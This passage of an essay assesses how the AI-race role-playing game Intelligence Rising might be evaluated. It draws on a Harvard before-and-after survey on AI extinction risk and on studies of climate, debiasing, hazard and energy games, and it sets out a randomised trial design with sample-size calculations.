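Better data should exist, because CSER says the team evaluates its exercises with surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitator's assessment, and that it would publish academic papers based on them "shortly". The 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues cites a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues, and the journal version describes a separate study using surveys and interviews. Mani, a CSER researcher, studies how effectively role-playing games about AI and other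 methods communicate global catastrophic risks, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

As of December 2026, neither the evaluation nor any survey results for Intelligence Rising appear to have been published. Academic papers often take years, so the delay doesn't mean that the results were disappointing, but the surveys can't count in the game's favour until they are published. Mani also contributed to the online version of the game, so the evaluation will not be fully independent.

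The Singapore Agreement game provides one piece of evidence about conduct. The person playing China applied a lesson from an earlier game, which counts as transfer, but the lesson was how to beat cooperative people.

### What a survey before and after can establish

The closest published measurement to the one CSER describes comes from a talk, not a game. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

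In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. Each time, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies continue largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

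| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Of these 89 people, 35 changed their answers, and 29 of those moved up. If each of the 35 had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of at least 29 moving up would be about 1 in 17,000. Outside news is very unlikely to explain the change because little more than an hour passed between the surveys, whereas it could explain a change over several months.

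The reason the answers moved is less clear. The audience saw the same questions again right after spending an hour with an author who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, so some people may have given the answer that seemed expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and point out that anonymous polling reduces it. Anonymity offers less protection in a game for 12 people, because a facilitator who has spent four hours with the players may be able to guess who wrote what.

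The Harvard event had no control group, which would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of attending. If another audience had listened to a sceptic for an hour and its estimates had also risen, simply thinking about the subject might explain the change. There was also no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the people who changed their estimates still held their new views a week later.

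The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Before the event, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since only 7% were left to persuade, the rise to 96% is very weak evidence of how persuasive the event was. Intelligence Rising has the same self-selection problem, since most of the groups that played it had asked to.

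The results also cover only people who chose to answer both surveys. If the attendees whose surveys Kestin and Soares could not match didn't change their views, the average change for the whole audience was about 3 points instead of 6.

The pattern by familiarity is plausible, because newcomers have more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard several new and convincing arguments might have concluded that they had known little beforehand. That alone would produce some of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

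All 89 people attended the same event, where they heard the same questions and saw how others reacted, so their answers are not independent. A different moderator or a single pointed question from the audience could have shifted many of the answers in another direction. The statistical tests assume independence, so they understate how much the result might change at another event.

Even so, the survey is a useful benchmark for AI games. An hour of talk was followed by a 12-point rise among people who knew a little about the subject. If a four-hour game did no better, any advantage it had would have to be in something else, such as helping players understand why competitors race.

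### What studies of other games have found

World Climate is probably the best-known game that resembles these workshops and has published results. Players act as delegates to the UN climate negotiations, and a computer model calculates the warming their pledges would cause. For *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 players in 39 sessions across eight countries before and after play. Players knew more about climate change afterwards, felt more urgency and hope, and were more inclined to learn and act.

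The study covered 39 sessions, close to the 43 that the Intelligence Rising facilitators analysed, so a small organisation can collect such data. With that many sessions, the result doesn't depend on a single good one. But the study only compared the same people before and after, and it measured their intentions to act rather than their actions.

The most useful finding for AI games is that people whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, while gains in knowledge were not linked to greater willingness. If the same is true of AI, a game could motivate officials without helping them understand the incentive to underinvest in safety. They might then push for a policy that makes the race worse.

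#### A game against a video

In two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) used either a computer game or an instructional video to teach people about common errors of judgement, such as looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. The researchers tested participants immediately afterwards and again at least two months later.

| | Immediately | At least two months later |
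|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bias after the game | at least 32% | at least 24% |
| Reduction in bias after the video | at least 19% | at least 19% |

On these minimum figures, the game's lead over the video shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first day to about 4 after two months. Both methods still worked by then, which suggests that a single session can have a lasting effect. But an evaluation that stopped on the first day would have greatly overstated the game's advantage.

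*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training improved students' decisions in a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. All 290 graduate students received the training, but the timetable put it before the case for some and after it for others. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial belief. The students did not know that the case was a test of the training, so they had no reason to please the trainers.

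These games were probably easier to learn from than Intelligence Rising, because each player practised a specific skill and received personal feedback on their mistakes. In an AI race game, a team may see the consequences of a choice only once, two hours later, after a facilitator's rulings and several dice rolls.

#### Games about natural hazards

Heidenreich and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on games about floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Only 42 evaluated the effect on players. Of these, 34 compared players before and after playing, eight had a control group and five followed up later. None of the 132 was preregistered, meaning no researchers had publicly committed to their methods before collecting data. Without preregistration, a team that measures ten outcomes can choose to report only the two that improved.

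Most of the studies that tested factual knowledge found that it rose. Twelve showed this by comparing players before and after the game, and three more also had a control group. These results are the strongest grounds for expecting an AI game to teach facts. However, the review found that none of the studies discussed whether players did better simply because they had seen the questions before.

The results were less favourable when researchers compared a game with another way of teaching. Without that comparison, each of the following three games could have seemed a simple success. In a New Zealand study, players became more confident that they could protect themselves, but no more so than people who had read a leaflet. Another study compared a game about volcanoes with a museum visit, and both groups learned more than a control group. In a third, players learned more than people taught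 by traditional methods, but people who took part in a drill learned the most.

A game about an earthquake had no significant effect on players' cooperation skills or their intention to help others. An earthquake scenario has no rival teams, so this result doesn't show how a competitive game about AI races would affect players. Still, organisers shouldn't assume that cooperating in a game makes people more cooperative.

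Only one of the 42 studies reported actual behaviour. After playing a game about local flooding, participants formed a community flood partnership. Organisers of AI workshops hope for this kind of outcome. But people who turn up to a game about floods in their own area may already want to act, and might have formed the partnership after an ordinary public meeting.

#### A test on the general population

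Most serious games are played by small, invited groups. In *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game*, Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen (2026) instead used a game about the energy transition as the treatment in a large, preregistered survey experiment in Switzerland. They thought an immersive game might influence opinion more than ordinary information does. In general, playing had no significant effect on support for energy policy or on players' sense of efficacy, roughly their belief that they can make a difference.

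The game did affect support for expanding particular energy sources, in the direction its model implied. This is both encouraging and a warning for AI games, because players may ignore the broad message and still absorb a specific assumption from the rules, for instance that export controls backfire or that Chinese companies do what Beijing wants.

The Swiss result deserves more weight than a typical study of a hazard game because Brückmann and colleagues committed to their analysis in advance and reported a result they had not hoped for. But it is weak evidence about the effects of Intelligence Rising, because a game in a mass survey can't include hours of negotiation or a debrief, the parts that designers of AI games think matter most.

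### Which results carry over to senior officials

None of these studies tested senior officials responding to an AI race. Their findings about evaluation should still apply, because officials can also remember test questions, want to please a host and forget what they learned. A study of officials therefore also needs a comparison group and a delayed test.

The size of any effect is much harder to generalize from students to officials. A minister who knows little about AI might respond as the newcomers at Harvard did. An official who has worked on AI policy for five years might respond more like those who had read a great deal, whose average estimate rose by only 3 points. Officials may also be more used than students to hearing confident predictions from people who want something from them.

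Knowledge gains will probably carry over best, at least for officials new to the subject. But one study in the hazard review found that only people who did not regularly play computer games learned from a game about heat, so players' habits can affect learning in ways that organisers don't expect. Intentions are less likely to carry over, because an official who decides to support inspections of AI laboratories needs a minister's backing, a budget and often another country's cooperation, while a student who decides to learn more about climate change needs only free time.

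The debiasing studies are the most relevant to how officials behave, because their participants, like officials, had to weigh evidence and choose between options. But those studies could check each decision for a known error, whereas many decisions in an AI race have no agreed answer. Restraint can be the wrong choice if the rival is likely to race, so an evaluation that gave players a point for every cautious choice would test whether they agreed with the organisers.

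### A trial of the workshops

A good trial would compare the game to a four-hour briefing and discussion on the same lessons, prepared by people who think briefings teach well. If the game's designers prepared the briefing, they might unintentionally make it dull.

Governments sometimes assign officials to training at random. The British government's Evaluation Task Force did so with a course that helps civil service analysts teach evaluation (*Evaluation Academy*, 2025). The comparison group was put on a waiting list and would get the course later, which makes random assignment easier for a department to accept. The trial's main outcomes were participants' confidence in delivering training and the size of their professional network, neither of which would show that an official makes better decisions.

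A trial of Intelligence Rising could work as follows:

1. Organisers recruit 24 officials or policy staff at a time for "a workshop on AI policy", without saying which kind.
2. Everyone answers questions about AI and solves a short decision problem.
3. A computer randomly assigns 12 people to the game and 12 to the briefing, which take place on the same day.
4. Everyone takes a short test on why competitors cut safety work.
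5. Six months later, a different organisation asks them all to advise on a new scenario.
6. Markers who don't know who played the game score the advice by rules fixed before the trial began.

The new scenario should have two versions, and each participant should answer both. For example, companies in two fictional countries could be close to releasing AI that can run a biological laboratory without human staff. In one version, an accident would do so much damage that the countries face a coordination problem, and inspections may be enough to uphold an agreement. In the other, the gain from releasing first is so large that they face a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections.

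Players who were merely frightened by the game may recommend slowing down in both versions, and players who came to believe that rivals always cheat may recommend racing in both. Only players who understand the incentive have a reason to change their advice between versions. The main score should therefore reward advice that fits the payoffs, not caution. Researchers could separately record whether players became more suspicious of foreign governments.

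#### How many people it would take

The size of the trial depends on how large an advantage it needs to detect. Researchers often measure this in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Suppose that the game beats the briefing by 0.3 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

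2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This calculation treats players as independent, but those in one session share a facilitator, a story and an ending. If a treaty collapses in the last turn, all 12 may leave more cynical. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the scores of people in the same session are. A value of 0.1 means that 10% of the variation in scores is between sessions and the rest is between people within them.

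With 12 people per session and a correlation of 0.1, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.1. Each arm then needs about 370 people, or 31 sessions. The briefings need the same adjustment because their participants also influence one another, so the whole trial would take 62 sessions and 744 people.

Nobody has published this correlation for an AI race game, so 0.1 is an assumption, and a lot depends on it:

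| The game's advantage over the briefing, in standard deviations | Sessions per arm, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 51 | 69 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

An advantage of 0.3 standard deviations may be optimistic. The average change at Harvard was about 0.26 standard deviations, assuming, as a guess, that estimates there had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A good briefing might produce as large a change, and the game would then have to beat it by 0.3. If the real advantage were 0.2, the trial would need 69 sessions in each arm.

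Larger sessions would help only a little. At a correlation of 0.1, each arm would need at least 18 sessions however many people played in each, because the differences between sessions would remain. Using the scores from before the workshop would help more. If they correlate at 0.7 with the later scores, and organisers assign people to sessions at random, each arm would need 24 sessions instead of 31.

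Dropouts further raise the number of sessions needed. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares could not match a second survey to 40 of the 129 people who had completed the first, even though both surveys took place on the same evening. If a third of the participants in a trial did not respond to the scenario six months later, each arm would need 38 sessions. Busy people might be the most likely not to respond, so organisers would also have to check whether more people had dropped out of one arm than the other.

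#### Making the trial practical

From 2020 to 2024, 43 games took place. At that pace, 31 sessions would take nearly three years. More facilitators would speed up the trial and also improve it, because if the same three people ran every game, the results might reflect their skill more than the game's design. With at least ten facilitators, each running several games, researchers could see how much the results depend on the facilitator.

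A trial of this size could include many policy advisers and middle-ranking officials but very few ministers. Organisers could run a separate, smaller study of senior people, as long as they admitted that it could detect only a large effect. With 11 sessions per arm, an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations would usually go undetected, and a department might wrongly conclude that the game was no better than a briefing. A result of zero in the larger trial would be much more informative, because a true advantage of more than about 0.2 standard deviations would then be unlikely.

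The team behind Intelligence Rising could take cheaper steps now. It could publish the survey results it already has, with the number of people who didn't answer. It could also randomly assign groups that have booked a session to receive the decision scenario either before or after they play. Every group would still get its workshop, and because all of them had asked to play, an interest in AI would not be mistaken for an effect of the game. This would compare the game with no workshop, so it could not show that the game works better than a briefing.

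Researchers need a different method to measure changes in policy, because there are too few governments and major decisions for random assignment. They could collect participants' policy papers from the year before a workshop and the two years after it, then look for proposals such as inspections of AI laboratories or shared limits on computing power. They could also ask the colleagues who received those papers where the ideas came from, without mentioning the game. A record of Michael McCaul's earlier statements, for instance, would have helped show whether the congressional war game changed his position. To see how often such proposals appear without the game, researchers could check the papers of officials in the same departments who are on a waiting list to play.
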